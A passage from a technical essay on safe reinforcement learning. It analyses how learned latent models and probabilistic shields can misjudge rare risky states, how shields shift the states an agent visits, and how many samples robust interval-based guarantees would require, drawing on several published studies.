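| Right in both corridors | about 4.8 | PPO |
| Up in the top corridor, right in the bottom one | about 8.0 | DeepSPI |
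| Up in both corridors | about −1.1 | neither |

PPO merged the two last cells and DeepSPI kept them apart, which confirms that a learned φ can merge states that a better policy would need to distinguish. PPO missed out on a reward but did not adopt the ruinous policy, so the experiment doesn't show the disaster. It also doesn't test rare states, because the agent enters the bottom corridor in one episode out of five. DeepSPI differs from PPO in both its losses and its limit on updates, and the maze results don't show which of these separated the cells. The authors justify the limit on updates by proving a bound on the model's error for new policies that stay close enough to the old one.

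Another way to deal with a changing policy is to stop averaging over the states it visits. In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) describe a "circular dependency" in which the state distribution they would use to check a policy shifts with the policy itself. They instead list every state in which some action could lead directly to an unsafe state, and require the policy to choose a safe action in each of them, however rarely it visits that state.

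This works without knowing the transition probabilities, but an engineer has to supply a function that marks each unsafe pair of state and action, so they would have to know in advance that the ledge is dangerous. The function also checks only one step ahead, so both choices at the fork in the example would pass, because the harm comes a step later. And because it counts any chance of harm as unsafe, no action on the main road would pass.

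### Whether the error matters to a policy that stays away

One can reply that a rare state should carry little weight. If a policy enters a region in a fraction p of its episodes, and the model is right everywhere else, the model's mistakes in that region can change the predicted failure rate by at most p, because the other episodes are unaffected. The model is completely wrong about the ledge, but its predicted failure rate for the whole policy is off by only half a percentage point.

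This reply is correct for the tested policy and fits the purpose of the bounds. Delgrange and colleagues (2021) aim to compare how the latent policy behaves in the real environment with how it behaves in the model, so they average the error over the states this policy visits.

The reply holds only if the bound is small compared with the risk people will accept. Suppose an operator tolerates failure in 6% of episodes. The model predicts 4.95%, and the bound for whole episodes (the average episode length times the loss) adds 0.5 percentage points. The total is 5.45%, so the policy correctly passes.

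Now suppose the chance of a collision on the main road falls from 5% to 0.01%. The loss is still 0.0005. The model now predicts a failure rate of about 0.01%, but the real rate is 0.51%, about fifty times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the ledge. An operator who tolerates 0.1% should reject this policy, but would accept it after looking only at the small loss and the predicted rate. The bound is still valid, because it allows for a rate of up to 0.51%. In general, once engineers have removed the common causes of failure, most of the remaining risk is in rare states.

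Certifying a failure rate below some limit requires a loss smaller than that limit divided by the average episode length. For a limit of 1% and episodes of 1,000 steps, the loss must be below 0.00001. The published losses for control tasks are thousands of times larger.

The average also does not reflect how bad each failure is. A collision that dents a bumper and a fall that kills someone count equally in the transition loss if the model's estimates of their probabilities are off by the same amount. An operator who cares more about the fall should consider its severity as well as its rarity when judging how much the error matters.

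### Counting failures instead

If the guarantee covers only the policy that was run, the engineer could count how often that policy fails without using the latent model. Both methods need runs of the same policy in the same environment, so using the latent model does not prevent any accidents during testing.

Counting also takes far fewer episodes. The table compares three tests at 95% confidence for episodes of at most ten steps. All limits are one-sided because only underestimating the risk is dangerous.

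| Accuracy or limit | Episodes without a failure that show the rate is below it | Episodes to estimate the failure rate by counting | Episodes to estimate the model's total error per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 15,000 | 1.5 million |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 1.5 million | 150 million |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 150 million | 15 billion |

The first test uses the exact formula behind the rule of three, so it works only if no failure occurs. The policy in the example, which fails in 5.45% of episodes, would have almost no chance of passing it. The other two tests use Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes the worst about how much the results vary, and sharper inequalities would need fewer episodes. Estimating the model's error takes a hundred times as many episodes as counting because the total error in an episode can range from 0 to 10, while a count is 0 or 1.

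For estimating a single failure rate of a single policy, then, counting failures is clearly better than using a model. A model is worth using only if it answers other questions.

An engineer can use the model to check many properties, such as a late delivery or a low battery, without new runs if the labels cover these events. Recorded runs can also be reused, so this advantage is smaller than it looks. Estimating how often each of 1,000 kinds of failure occurs, to within 0.01, takes about 50,000 episodes in total, compared with 15,000 for a single kind. The model is more useful for properties that nobody thought of before the test, because the bisimulation bound already covers them.

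It can also give a value for any latent state, such as the chance of a crash from the moment the wind picks up. Estimating that chance by counting crashes would require either starting episodes in that state or waiting for it to occur. But the error bound for a single state is divided by the fraction of time spent in that state, so the guarantee is weakest for rare states, which are the ones an engineer would most want to avoid waiting for.

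The strongest argument for a model is that it allows planning with reusable parts. In the building that Delgrange and colleagues studied in 2024, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm could not learn to reach the target across the whole grid, even with extra rewards to guide it. But policies for single rooms were learnable, and a planner could combine them. If each of nine rooms has four policies, there are 4⁹ = 262,144 ways to assign one policy to each room, but only 36 policies to assess. Discounting makes the policies easy to combine because their values multiply. If leaving one room after i steps is worth γⁱ and leaving the next after j steps is worth γʲ, leaving both is worth γⁱ⁺ʲ.

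The planner also has to remember which door the agent came in through. In one of the paper's examples, the safe way out of a room is different for each entrance. The paper proves that remembering the previous room is enough to make the best possible plan with a given set of policies. The planning model therefore needs only one state for each way of entering a room, plus one for failure.

An engineer could also get the success rate for each policy and entrance by counting. The latent model is useful when a new plan changes the exact positions where the agent arrives, because the engineer can recompute the success rate from the values of those positions. Some of those positions may have been rare in training, so the model's errors there would have had little effect on the loss.

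A shield needs even more from the model, because its decisions depend on the risk of actions that the tested policy almost never takes.

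## How a shield changes which states are visited

A shield's decisions also change which states the agent visits. A local loss measured before the engineer switches on the shield is therefore an average over states the agent may no longer visit.

### What a shield needs from the model

The policy rarely goes to the ledge, so the model's mistake about it shifts the policy's predicted failure rate by only half a percentage point. A shield computes the risk of each action as if the agent were certain to take it, so the same mistake shifts the computed risk at the ledge by 50 percentage points.

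The backward computation also carries the mistake to earlier states, because it keeps the lowest risk of any action at each state. The model gives the ledge a risk of 0, so the fork also gets a risk of 0, although its true risk is 5%. Suppose that three steps earlier the agent could have turned into a tunnel where only 0.5% of trips fail. With the true probabilities, a shield with a 1% risk limit would block the way to the fork and leave the tunnel open. With the learned model, it leaves both open because the fork's computed risk is 0.

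Keeping the lowest estimates creates a bias even when each estimate is unbiased. Suppose a state has ten actions, all with a true risk of 5%, and the agent has tried each of them 20 times. The chance of no failures in 20 tries is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so on average three or four of the actions have no failures. A single failure gives an estimate of 5%, so a shield with a limit of 1% permits exactly the actions with no failures. Their estimated risk is 0, but their true risk is still 5%. A planner introduces the same kind of bias when it selects states whose value the model overestimates.

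Some shields compare actions with one another. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), the shield blocks an action if its risk exceeds that of the safest action by more than a threshold δ. This design always leaves the agent at least one action, but whether it blocks one action depends on the model's estimate for another. With δ = 0.01, the shield blocks the main road because its risk of 0.05, which the model estimates exactly right, is too far above the ledge's supposed risk of 0.

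### The shield at the fork

The agent now has a shield with an absolute risk limit of 1% and a horizon of at least two steps, so the risk computed at the fork includes the step after the road or the ledge. In the model, the risk is 5% for the main road and 0 for the ledge. The shield blocks the main road and permits the ledge, so the agent takes the ledge in every episode.

| Quantity | Without the shield | With the shield |
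|---|---|---|
| Main road's share of time | 0.099 | 0 |
| Ledge's share of time | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Transition loss | 0.0005 | 0.05 |
| Failure rate in the model | 4.95% | 0 |
| Real failure rate | 5.45% | 50% |

The model, φ and the environment are the same in both columns. The loss of 0.0005 was measured correctly, but it was an average for a policy that the agent no longer follows.

A stricter limit makes this shield more dangerous. With a limit of 10%, the shield permits both actions and the failure rate stays at 5.45%. Lowering the limit to 1% raises the real failure rate to 50%, while the rate the model predicts falls from 4.95% to 0. A shield that used the true probabilities, and chose the least risky action when none met the limit, would have a failure rate of 5% at either setting. It would block only the ledge at 10%, and at 1% it would reject both actions and fall back on the main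 road.

Under the looser limit, the shield permits the ledge, and an agent that keeps learning may come to take it every time if it learns that the ledge is quicker. A shield's guarantee has to cover every policy it permits, so an error estimate for one policy is not enough.

### From the old loss to the new one

Jiang's condition for reusing old data also limits how much the loss can grow under a shield, and the proof takes one line. Let ξ(s, a) be the weight of a state and action under the old policy, ξ′(s, a) its weight under the new one, and e(s, a) the model's one-step error. If the new policy visits only pairs that the old one visited, then

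L_new = Σ ξ′(s, a) e(s, a) = Σ ξ(s, a) · [ξ′(s, a) / ξ(s, a)] · e(s, a) ≤ C · L_old,

where C is the largest value of the density ratio in the square brackets. The equalities only multiply and divide by the same weight. The inequality replaces every ratio by the largest one, which is allowed because no error is negative.

At the fork, C is 100, so the bound on the new loss is 0.05. This equals the actual loss under the shield because all of the model's error is on the ledge. If the error had been on the main road instead, with the same old loss, the shield would have reduced the loss to 0, since the main road's ratio is 0.

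The engineer usually can't compute C. The importance ratio of an action, which is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, is easy to calculate when both policies are available. But C also includes the change in how often the agent reaches each state, which depends on the real dynamics. Small changes in action probabilities can compound into large changes in how often the agent reaches a state. If the agent can reach a state only by making 50 particular choices, and each choice becomes 1.1 times as likely, it reaches that state 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, times as often.

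If episodes last at most H steps and no action ratio exceeds r, no sequence of events becomes more than rᴴ times as likely, so the expected total error per episode grows by at most a factor of rᴴ. In the running example, the total was 0.005. If every action became at most 1.1 times as likely, the total after ten steps would be at most 0.005 × 1.1¹⁰, or 0.013. This bound also limits the gap in the failure rate. With episodes of 1,000 steps, even a ratio of 1.005 allows the total to grow 147-fold.

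### A bound from the old policy's data

In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange and colleagues prove a bound that uses only the action ratios and has no such power in it. Their Theorem 2 compares the total discounted reward of a new policy in the environment with its total in the model:

|J − J̄| ≤ N · (L_R/γ + K L_P) / (1/D − γ).

J is the new policy's expected total from the start, and J̄ is the model's prediction of it. N, L_R and L_P come from the old policy's runs. N is the average episode length, and L_R and L_P are the losses under that policy's stationary distribution. K is a bound on how much the model's value can change between latent states, and D is the largest importance ratio. The theorem requires γ > ½ and D < 1/γ.

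For the discounted probability of failure, there is no reward error and K is 1, so the bound becomes N · L_P / (1/D − γ). If the policy doesn't change, D is 1 and this is the earlier start-state bound.

The proof changes one step of the earlier derivation. Let g(s) be the value gap for the new policy, and average it over the old policy's states. The gap at a state depends on the errors and later gaps that follow from the new policy's actions. Rewriting an average over new actions as an average over old ones multiplies each term by an importance ratio, which is at most D. After this rewriting, the agent takes its next step with the old policy, and that step leaves the old stationary distribution ξ unchanged. The result is

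E_ξ[g] ≤ γ D (L_P + E_ξ[g]),

and solving for the average gap gives

E_ξ[g] ≤ γ L_P / (1/D − γ).

The proof needs no density ratio for states because it always averages over the old policy's states. However, D multiplies the discount factor, so errors one step later have weight γD instead of γ, and errors two steps later have weight (γD)². The series has a finite sum only if γD is below 1.

At γ = 0.99, no action's probability may increase by more than about 1% in relative terms, so an action with probability 0.01 may rise to just under 0.0101. The next table shows the effect on the bound and gives the bound's value in the running example, where N is 10 and L_P is 0.0005.

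| Largest importance ratio D | Bound compared with an unchanged policy | Start-state bound in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1.002 | 1.25 times | 0.62 |
| 1.005 | 1.99 times | 0.995 |
| 1.009 | 9.3 times | 4.6 |
| 1.0101 or more | no bound | no bound |

A ratio of 1.005 doubles the bound, which is enough to make it useless in the example. A smaller discount factor allows larger changes. At γ = 0.9 an action may become up to 11% more likely, but the bound then barely constrains failures more than a few dozen steps away. Since γ must be above ½, the theorem never covers a ratio of 2 or more, so it does not apply to the shield at the fork, whose ratio is 100.

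### Blocking an action

Any shield that changes the policy violates the theorem's conditions, even when its ratios are small. The theorem requires the new policy to give positive probability to exactly the same actions as the old one in every state. It also sets a lower limit on the ratios, since each must lie between 2 − C and C for some C between 1 and 1/γ. When a shield blocks an action that the policy sometimes took, the action's probability and ratio both drop to 0.

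However, rewriting the average in the derivation above requires only that the new policy adds no actions. It can remove some. Delgrange and colleagues also use the same neighbourhood of policies to prove that a sequence of limited updates converges to the best policy. Forbidding the removal of actions makes sense for that proof, because under a limit on ratios an action whose probability reached 0 could never return.

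This leaves a version of the bound that does cover mild shields. Suppose the shield blocks actions that together have probability b in some state, and the agent chooses among the rest in their old proportions. Each remaining action becomes 1/(1 − b) times as likely. If b is the largest such probability in any state, then 1/D = 1 − b, and the bound on the gap in the discounted failure probability is

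N · L_P / (1 − b − γ).

At γ = 0.99, the bound applies only if the shield blocks less than 1% of the policy's choices in each state. Blocking 0.5% doubles the bound. The ideal shield for the fork blocks the ledge and would reduce the loss to 0, but it fails this test because the policy takes the ledge exactly 1% of the time, which makes the bound's denominator 0.

The effect of a shield also depends on what replaces the blocked action. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) describes the two usual methods, handing over to a fixed fallback controller and drawing random actions until one is safe. Suppose a drone flies east with probability 0.6, flies north with probability 0.39 and hovers with probability 0.01, and the shield blocks east. Choosing among the remaining actions in their old proportions makes each of them 2.5 times as likely.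 A fallback controller that always hovers makes hovering 61 times as likely. If the policy had never hovered, the ratio of new to old probability would be infinite, and runs without the shield would contain no evidence about what happens when the drone hovers.

If a shield seldom intervenes, the engineer can get a simpler guarantee by counting the episodes in which it does. An agent with a shield behaves as it would without one until the shield first replaces an action. If this happens in a fraction q of episodes, the shield can raise the real failure rate by at most q. The engineer can estimate q before switching on the shield by counting the recorded episodes in which it would have blocked an action. A shield that would have intervened in one episode out of a thousand can add at most 0.1 percentage points to the failure rate. At the fork q is 99%, so the engineer could have seen from the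 count that the old runs are almost no guide to the new behaviour. The guarantee no longer holds if the agent continues to learn with the shield on.

### Cautious shields

Shields can also move the agent towards states that the model describes well. Suppose φ gives the ledge its own latent state, and the shield blocks an action when the upper end of the interval for its risk exceeds 10%. In a run of 33,424 steps, the agent crosses the main road about 3,300 times and the ledge about 33 times, with about 17 falls from the ledge. The upper end is a little above 5% for the main road and above 10% for the ledge, so the shield permits the main road and blocks the ledge. It would also block a ledge that the agent had never tried, because with no data the upper end is close to 1. With the shield, the agent takes only the main road, so the largest density ratio is 1/0.99, or about 1.01, and the loss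 falls from 0.0005 to 0.

A shield that blocks actions with little data tends to keep the agent in states the old policy visited often, which carry the most weight in the old loss.

This protection depends on φ. If φ maps the ledge and ordinary ground to the same latent state, the fall rate in that state is only about 0.5%, and more data narrows the interval around this figure. Even a cautious shield with a limit of 1% would then eventually permit the ledge, because the interval accounts for the uncertainty from having few samples but not for the error from merging two different states.

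Caution can also leave the agent unable to do its task. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, describes a shield that lets a robot follow its learned policy only if a backup policy could keep the robot safe from the next state onwards. The simplest backup policy keeps a resting robot at rest, for example by keeping a walking robot standing upright. With this backup, the shield permits only states of rest, so the robot never moves. Bastani therefore trains a second backup policy that brings a moving robot safely to a stop, so that more states count as recoverable. The dynamics in this work are known and deterministic, so model error does not cause the confinement. With a learned model, though, the local loss measured while the robot stands still would be very low, and it would not show how accurate the model is when the robot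 walks.

Optimistic errors, where the model underestimates a risk, are dangerous but tend to be short-lived, because the shield permits the action, the agent takes it, and accidents expose the mistake. When the model is pessimistic and overestimates a risk, the shield blocks the action, so no new data arrive to correct the estimate and the error can last indefinitely.

### Shields recomputed during training

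Brorholt and colleagues show both effects in experiments with agents that learn while the shield changes. They assume that the engineer knows which next states each action can lead to, but not how likely each state is. This rules out the mistake in the running example, because a model that lists a fall among the possible outcomes can't give it probability 0.

The agent learns by Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each state. All its transitions go into a database, and every 1,000 episodes a program uses them to re-estimate the transition probabilities and compute a new shield. By default, the shield uses the worst probabilities within each interval and permits an action if the resulting risk over the next 100 steps is at most 5%. If no action passes, it permits those whose risk is within one percentage point of the safest action's.

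Brorholt and colleagues tested 21 configurations and ran each of them 100 times. They used five environments:

- **Aircraft** (1,665 states): the agent has to keep its distance from another plane, which changes altitude at random.
- **Antlion** (400 states): an ant has to get round a predator to a goal on the other side, and may slip towards the predator.
- **Sinkholes** (400 states): there are several goals with different rewards, and holes to avoid.
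- **Crossroads** (202 states): the agent chooses at the start between a safe road and a more rewarding, riskier one, and follows it for 100 steps.
- **Gravity** (2,000 states): the agent collects rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well without falling in.

They compared the adaptive shield with an "oracle" shield computed from the true probabilities, and with an agent that had no shield, only a penalty for violations. In most environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations during training as the oracle. In the gravity environment, the final policy ended 99.2% of its episodes in an unsafe state without a shield, 4.5% with the oracle, and 3.9% with the default adaptive shield. However, the average reward was only 8.27 with the adaptive shield, compared with 19.86 with the oracle.

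The first shield update visibly reduced reward in the antlion, sinkholes and gravity environments. Before that update there are no data, so every action seems to exceed the limit and the shield mostly uses its fallback rule, which compares actions with one another. If every action has a worst-case risk close to 1, every action is also close to the safest, so the first shield may well block very little. After 1,000 episodes the estimates differ between actions, and the new shield blocks some that the agent had learned to rely on. Brorholt and colleagues describe the agent as effectively facing a different environment. Jin and colleagues make the same point about agents that are first shielded after training. In the three environments here, the agent was still learning, and its reward recovered over time.

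Maps of how often each state was visited over 10,000 episodes in the antlion environment show that agents with interval-based shields found the goal but kept to a few narrow paths. The agent without a shield and the one with the oracle shield explored more freely around their routes. A shield based on single best estimates kept the agent almost entirely near the start.

The smoothing in those best estimates is a plausible reason. With no data, this method gives all possible next states the same probability, so a slip towards the predator starts at 50% if a move has two possible outcomes. The prior counts are large, so the estimate is still 26% after 20 tries with one slip. Unlike the widest intervals, these estimates differ between actions from the start. Cells further from the predator seem safer, and the fallback rule can hold the agent there. The published results don't test this explanation.

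### When robust shields were less safe

In the aircraft environment, shields built on worst-case assumptions did not produce the safest policies. With the default settings, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, above the 5% limit that the shield applies to each action.

Brorholt and colleagues explain this by the order in which the agent learns. The agent first finds an imperfect route and visits it often, which narrows the intervals there. Less familiar states keep wide intervals and therefore high worst-case risks, so the shield holds the agent to the familiar route even if a safer one exists. Suppose the familiar action has a true risk of 8% and an interval from 7% to 9%, while a rarely tried action has a true risk of 3% and an interval from 0% to 25%. Both upper ends exceed a 5% limit, so a robust shield permits only the familiar action, which has the lower upper end. An optimistic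 shield uses the lower ends and permits the rarely tried action, so the agent soon collects enough data to show that this action is safer.

The agent visited the familiar states often because they were profitable, and the visits made them seem safer. As a result, the adaptive shield took slightly more risk than the oracle in this environment and so earned slightly more reward. The other plane's random movements also take a lot of data to learn, so the shield used its fallback rule most of the time.

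The experiments with different update intervals fit this explanation. Each column of the table is for a different number of episodes between updates, and each cell gives the final policy's average reward and the percentage of its episodes that were unsafe.

| Environment | Every 250 | Every 500 | Every 1,000 | Every 1,500 | Every 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 14.94, 12.9% | 14.99, 10.5% | 14.89, 8.3% | 14.81, 7.8% | 14.72, 7.0% |
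| Antlion | −10.74, 9.7% | −10.46, 11.0% | 5.27, 4.5% | 6.17, 3.7% | 6.06, 4.0% |
| Sinkholes | 78.71, 5.4% | 84.78, 4.1% | 57.05, 3.6% | 54.40, 3.6% | 57.93, 3.6% |
| Crossroads | 5.12, 0.0% | 5.12, 0.0% | 5.12, 0.0% | 5.12, 0.0% | 5.12, 0.0% |
| Gravity | −2.32, 0.0% | 2.95, 1.9% | 8.27, 3.9% | 11.02, 3.5% | 12.92, 8.2% |

In the aircraft environment, the policies are safer when the agent collects more data before the first update, as one would expect if an early shield locks the agent into an early route. The antlion results show the same pattern, and early shields also ruin the reward there. In the gravity environment, early shields produce an agent that is perfectly safe but achieves nothing. A longer interval both delays the first update and makes later updates less frequent, so these results don't separate the two effects.

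The crossroads environment resembles the fork, because one choice determines the next 100 steps. Shields that looked up to 75 steps ahead let the agent take the rewarding road, and 40.1% of the final policy's episodes were unsafe. With a horizon of 100 steps, the final policy took the safe road and no episodes were unsafe. The shield's horizon therefore determined which road the final policy took, and a loss measured on one road averages over states that a policy on the other road never visits.

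Brorholt and colleagues tracked the model's error, but they averaged it equally over all states and actions whose outcome is uncertain. Most of the improvement in this average came at the first update. After that, the estimates kept improving on the transitions that the agent used, but this hardly affected the average. The results therefore don't include the loss under each successive policy, which the bounds require.

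### Exploring outside the shield

During training, the agent takes a random action at 5% of steps. By default, it chooses from all actions, including those that the shield blocks. Brorholt and colleagues compared this with choosing only from permitted actions. Under that restriction, the agent eventually stopped trying anything new once the shield had found one acceptable route. The restriction made no significant difference to the reward in some environments, where the first route was good enough, but it kept the agent from finding better routes in the antlion and gravity environments.

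An agent that ignores the shield at 5% of steps trains without full protection. In an aircraft episode of 20 steps, the chance of at least one unprotected choice is 64%, and on a road of 100 steps it is over 99%. The shield would have permitted some of these random choices anyway, but the guarantee no longer holds during training.

The extra data also arrive slowly in states deep behind the shield's boundary. With four actions to choose from, the agent picks a particular one at random in one step out of 80. To cross three cells where the shield blocks the way forward, it needs three such choices in a row, which happens once in 512,000 attempts. Brorholt and colleagues suggest favouring poorly explored actions instead of choosing uniformly, and also starting with an optimistic shield and making it stricter over time.

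### Measuring the loss again

The obvious response to a changed distribution is to run the agent with its shield and measure the loss again. At the fork, this would expose the model's mistake almost at once, because the shield now sends the agent onto the ledge in every episode. The model gives a fall there probability 0, but the chance of ten episodes without a fall is about one in a thousand. Under the original policy, a fall happened only once in 200 episodes.

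But the agent has to fall to produce each piece of that evidence. The test for independent samples needs 33,424 episodes with one recorded step each, and the agent would fall in about 16,700 of them. These falls do no harm in a simulator. With a real robot, the engineer should stop at the first outcome that is impossible under the model.

The engineer can sometimes estimate the loss under the shield from old runs, without new accidents, by weighting each recorded episode by the product of its importance ratios. At the fork, an episode on the ledge gets a weight of 1/0.01 = 100 and an episode on the main road gets a weight of 0. In the original run of 33,424 steps, the roughly 17 falls contribute 17 × 100 / 33,424, or about 0.05, which is the loss under the shield. Random variation in the number of falls gives this estimate a standard error of about 0.012. The method fails if the old policy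 never took the new actions. In long episodes with many changed choices, the weights also become so uneven that a few episodes determine the result.

After a new measurement, the engineer would refit the model, compute a new shield and start again. This loop works at the fork if φ changes too. Once the ledge has its own latent state, with a risk of 50%, taking the main road is the least risky action, so the agent stays on it, with a failure rate of 5%.

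If φ stays fixed, the loop may never settle. Suppose the ledge still shares a latent state with a stretch of ordinary ground that the agent crosses once per episode on its way to the fork. After each round, the program re-estimates the shared state's fall probability by counting falls in the latest data, but keeps its 5% estimate for the main road. The limit is 1%, and when no action meets it, the shield falls back on the least risky one.

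| Source of the latest data | Estimated risk on the ledge | Shield's choice | Real failure rate that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 0.5% | Ledge | 50% |
| Agent on the ledge | 25% | Main road | 5% |
| Agent on the main road | 0 | Ledge | 50% |

The last two rows then repeat forever. When the agent takes the ledge, half of its visits to the shared state are on the ledge, and half of those end in a fall, so the estimated risk is 25%. When it takes the main road, every visit to the shared state is on ordinary ground, so the estimate returns to 0.

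Keeping all the old data slows the cycle but doesn't end it. The falls stay in the count, but each round on the main road adds safe visits to ordinary ground, which lowers the estimated failure rate. When the estimate drops below 5%, the ledge seems the better choice again. If rounds are of equal length, the agent takes the ledge in about one round in nine over the long run. Its long-run failure rate is then 1/9 × 50% + 8/9 × 5% = 10%, nearly twice the rate without any shield.

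The agents in Brorholt and colleagues' experiments can't fail in this way, because they have no φ that merges states. But Brorholt and colleagues warn that their loop need not converge to the true model either, and report that it sometimes failed in practice. All their estimators approach the true probabilities if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. A shield prevents the agent from doing so, because it treats an action known to be risky the same as one that hasn't been tried enough.

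*Deep SPI* suggests small steps as a remedy. The engineer would let the shield shift the action probabilities slightly, then measure the loss again and refit φ after each shift. At γ = 0.99, doubling an action's probability requires at least 69 rounds. Over those rounds at the fork, the ledge's probability would rise from 0.01 to 0.02 and the real failure rate from 5.45% to 5.9%, while the model predicted a fall to 4.9%. An engineer who compared the two failure rates would notice the discrepancy long before the real one reached 50%.

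A full certificate at each round is impractical. With episodes of ten steps and a ratio of 1.005, keeping the sampling error in the start-state bound below 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 59 billion independent steps per round. More rounds also provide no evidence about an action that every policy in the sequence avoids. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead build their shield for an unknown environment from samples of each state and action, whether or not any policy would choose that action.

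## What a bound for every state and action would cost

A bound that covers every state and action doesn't depend on the agent's policy, so it still holds when a shield sends the agent somewhere new. For a finite model, an engineer can get such a bound by sampling every state-action pair many times. Most of the sampling is needed because there are many pairs and because small errors add up over a long run.

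### From counts to intervals

A model with 400 states, 4 actions in each state and 4 possible next states for each action has 1,600 state-action pairs and 6,400 transitions, which is small by the standards of real applications. Two of the environments that Brorholt and colleagues used for adaptive shielding also have 400 states.

The first step is to turn the data into an interval MDP. If a pair occurred n times and a certain next state followed k times, the estimated probability of that transition is k/n. By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate is off by η or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2nη²). The engineer wants all 6,400 intervals to be right at once with probability 1 − δ. The chance that at least one is wrong is no larger than the sum of the separate chances, so each transition gets an error probability of δ_T = δ/6,400. Setting 2·exp(−2nη²) equal to δ_T gives

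η = √(log(2/δ_T) / (2n)), or n = log(2/δ_T) / (2η²).

With δ = 0.1, log(2/δ_T) is 11.76, so intervals of ±0.01 need about 58,800 samples per state-action pair, or 94 million in total. Leaving out the square root would incorrectly give intervals of ±0.0001 for the same data.

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) uses this form. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) does too, but its text divides the half-width η, instead of the error probability, by the number of transitions. Taken literally, this would make every interval thousands of times too narrow, so it is probably a slip.

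If δ applied to a single transition, the bound would need about 15,000 samples. Dividing δ among all 6,400 transitions raises this less than fourfold, because δ appears only inside the logarithm. The total is large because the sampling has to be repeated at 1,600 state-action pairs.

The second step is to compute the worst risk that the intervals allow. Suppose an action leads to a crash with estimated probability 0.04, to a narrow street with probability 0.30 and to open sky with probability 0.66, all ±0.01. The risk of a later crash is 0.2 from the street and 0 from the sky. The computation starts with the lower ends, 0.03, 0.29 and 0.65, which leaves a probability of 0.03 to assign. It assigns as much as possible to the worst outcome first, so the crash gets 0.02, which brings it to its upper end, and the street gets the remaining 0.01. The worst-case risk is 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.11,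 compared with 0.10 for the estimates. Repeating this backwards from the unsafe states gives a worst-case risk for every action in the model. The model checkers PRISM and Storm already support this computation.

Galesloot and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every action that passes this test also meets the risk limit under the true probabilities. They assume that the engineer knows which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible, and that every state has at least one action that passes. Like other thresholds on single actions, this one does not account for risk the agent has already taken.

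The theorem holds for any number of samples. With few samples, the intervals are wide and the shield blocks nearly every action. More data make the shield less restrictive without making it safer.

### Errors over a hundred steps

Even an interval of ±0.01 may be too wide for a shield, which has to predict many steps ahead. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) warns that errors in a learned MDP may accumulate along a path.

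If the total variation distance is at most t for every state and action, the earlier finite-horizon bound limits the error in the risk of failing within H steps to H·t. A slightly tighter limit is 1 − (1 − t)ᴴ, because we can match the random outcomes of the environment and the model so that both take the same H steps with probability at least (1 − t)ᴴ.

With four next states and errors of up to 0.01 in each probability, t can be as large as 0.02. Over 100 steps the tighter limit is then 0.87, which barely constrains the risk.

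Some environments are this sensitive. On the risky road in the crossroads environment of Brorholt and colleagues, 40.1% of episodes end in an unsafe state within 100 steps. If every step is equally dangerous, the chance of slipping is about 0.5% per step. An interval of ±0.01 around that figure runs from 0 to 1.5%, so the risk over 100 steps could be between 0 and 78%.

To keep the 100-step error within 0.05, t must be at most 0.0005, so each interval has to be ±0.00025. Intervals 40 times narrower need 40² = 1,600 times as many samples, about 94 million per pair, or 150 billion in all. This keeps the risk computed from the estimates within 0.05 of the truth. A robust shield uses the worst probabilities in the intervals, which can be twice as far from the true ones as the estimates are, so it may overstate the risk by up to 0.1. Halving that error takes four times as many samples, or 600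 billion.

### Getting to the state

These totals assume a simulator that the engineer can set to any state. Each sample then takes one step, even for a state-action pair that the agent would almost never reach.

If every run has to begin at the usual start, sampling a state-action pair that comes up once in 10,000 steps takes 10,000 times as many steps as it would if runs could begin at that pair. Intervals of ±0.01 for such a pair take about 588 million steps, and the 100-step target takes 940 billion. The same steps also provide data on other pairs, so the rarest pair determines the total number of steps. The engineer can design policies that visit rare states more often, but this requires some knowledge of how to reach them.

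In the running example, the agent visits the ledge once in 1,000 steps, so collecting 58,800 samples there would take about 59 million steps and include 29,400 falls. Brorholt and colleagues assume they cannot choose the state in which the agent starts, so they also care about safety during data collection. They found that the robust shield with Hoeffding intervals sometimes failed to become precise enough because it needed too much data.

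Galesloot and colleagues have only a fixed dataset, collected by a baseline policy. If that policy never took an action that could lead to a serious accident, the shield blocks the action permanently, because the engineer can't collect more data about it.

### What makes it cheaper

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable case, an event with probability ½. Clopper-Pearson intervals, which come from the exact binomial distribution, are narrower for rare events. The next table shows how many samples each pair needs for the upper end of the interval to be 0.01 above the estimate, with the same δ_T.

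| How often the next state followed | Hoeffding | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 58,800 | about 1,170 |
| 5% of the time | 58,800 | about 10,000 |
| Half the time | 58,800 | about 46,700 |

For accidents, which should be rare, the saving can be as large as fiftyfold.

Bounding the total variation distance directly also reduces the number of samples needed for the 100-step target, from 94 million to 24.6 million per pair. This distance is the largest error in the probability of any set of next states, so the bound applies Hoeffding's inequality to the 14 sets that four next states form, excluding the empty set and the full one. Adding up four separate intervals requires more samples because it ignores that errors in separate transitions partly cancel.

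An engineer who knows the graph of possible transitions doesn't have to estimate anything for actions with only one possible outcome. If only a tenth of the pairs have random outcomes, the total number of samples needed for intervals of ±0.01 falls from 94 million to 7.6 million. The graph also limits how many next states the engineer has to consider. Without that limit, any of the 400 states might follow, the number of sets grows to about 2⁴⁰⁰, and the 100-step target requires 574 million samples per pair instead of 24.6 million.

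An engineer who doesn't know the graph can sometimes learn it from samples. If every possible transition has a probability of at least 5%, about 250 samples per state-action pair are enough to see every transition, with 90% confidence for the whole model. But 250 samples of a pair would almost certainly miss an accident that has a probability of one in a million.

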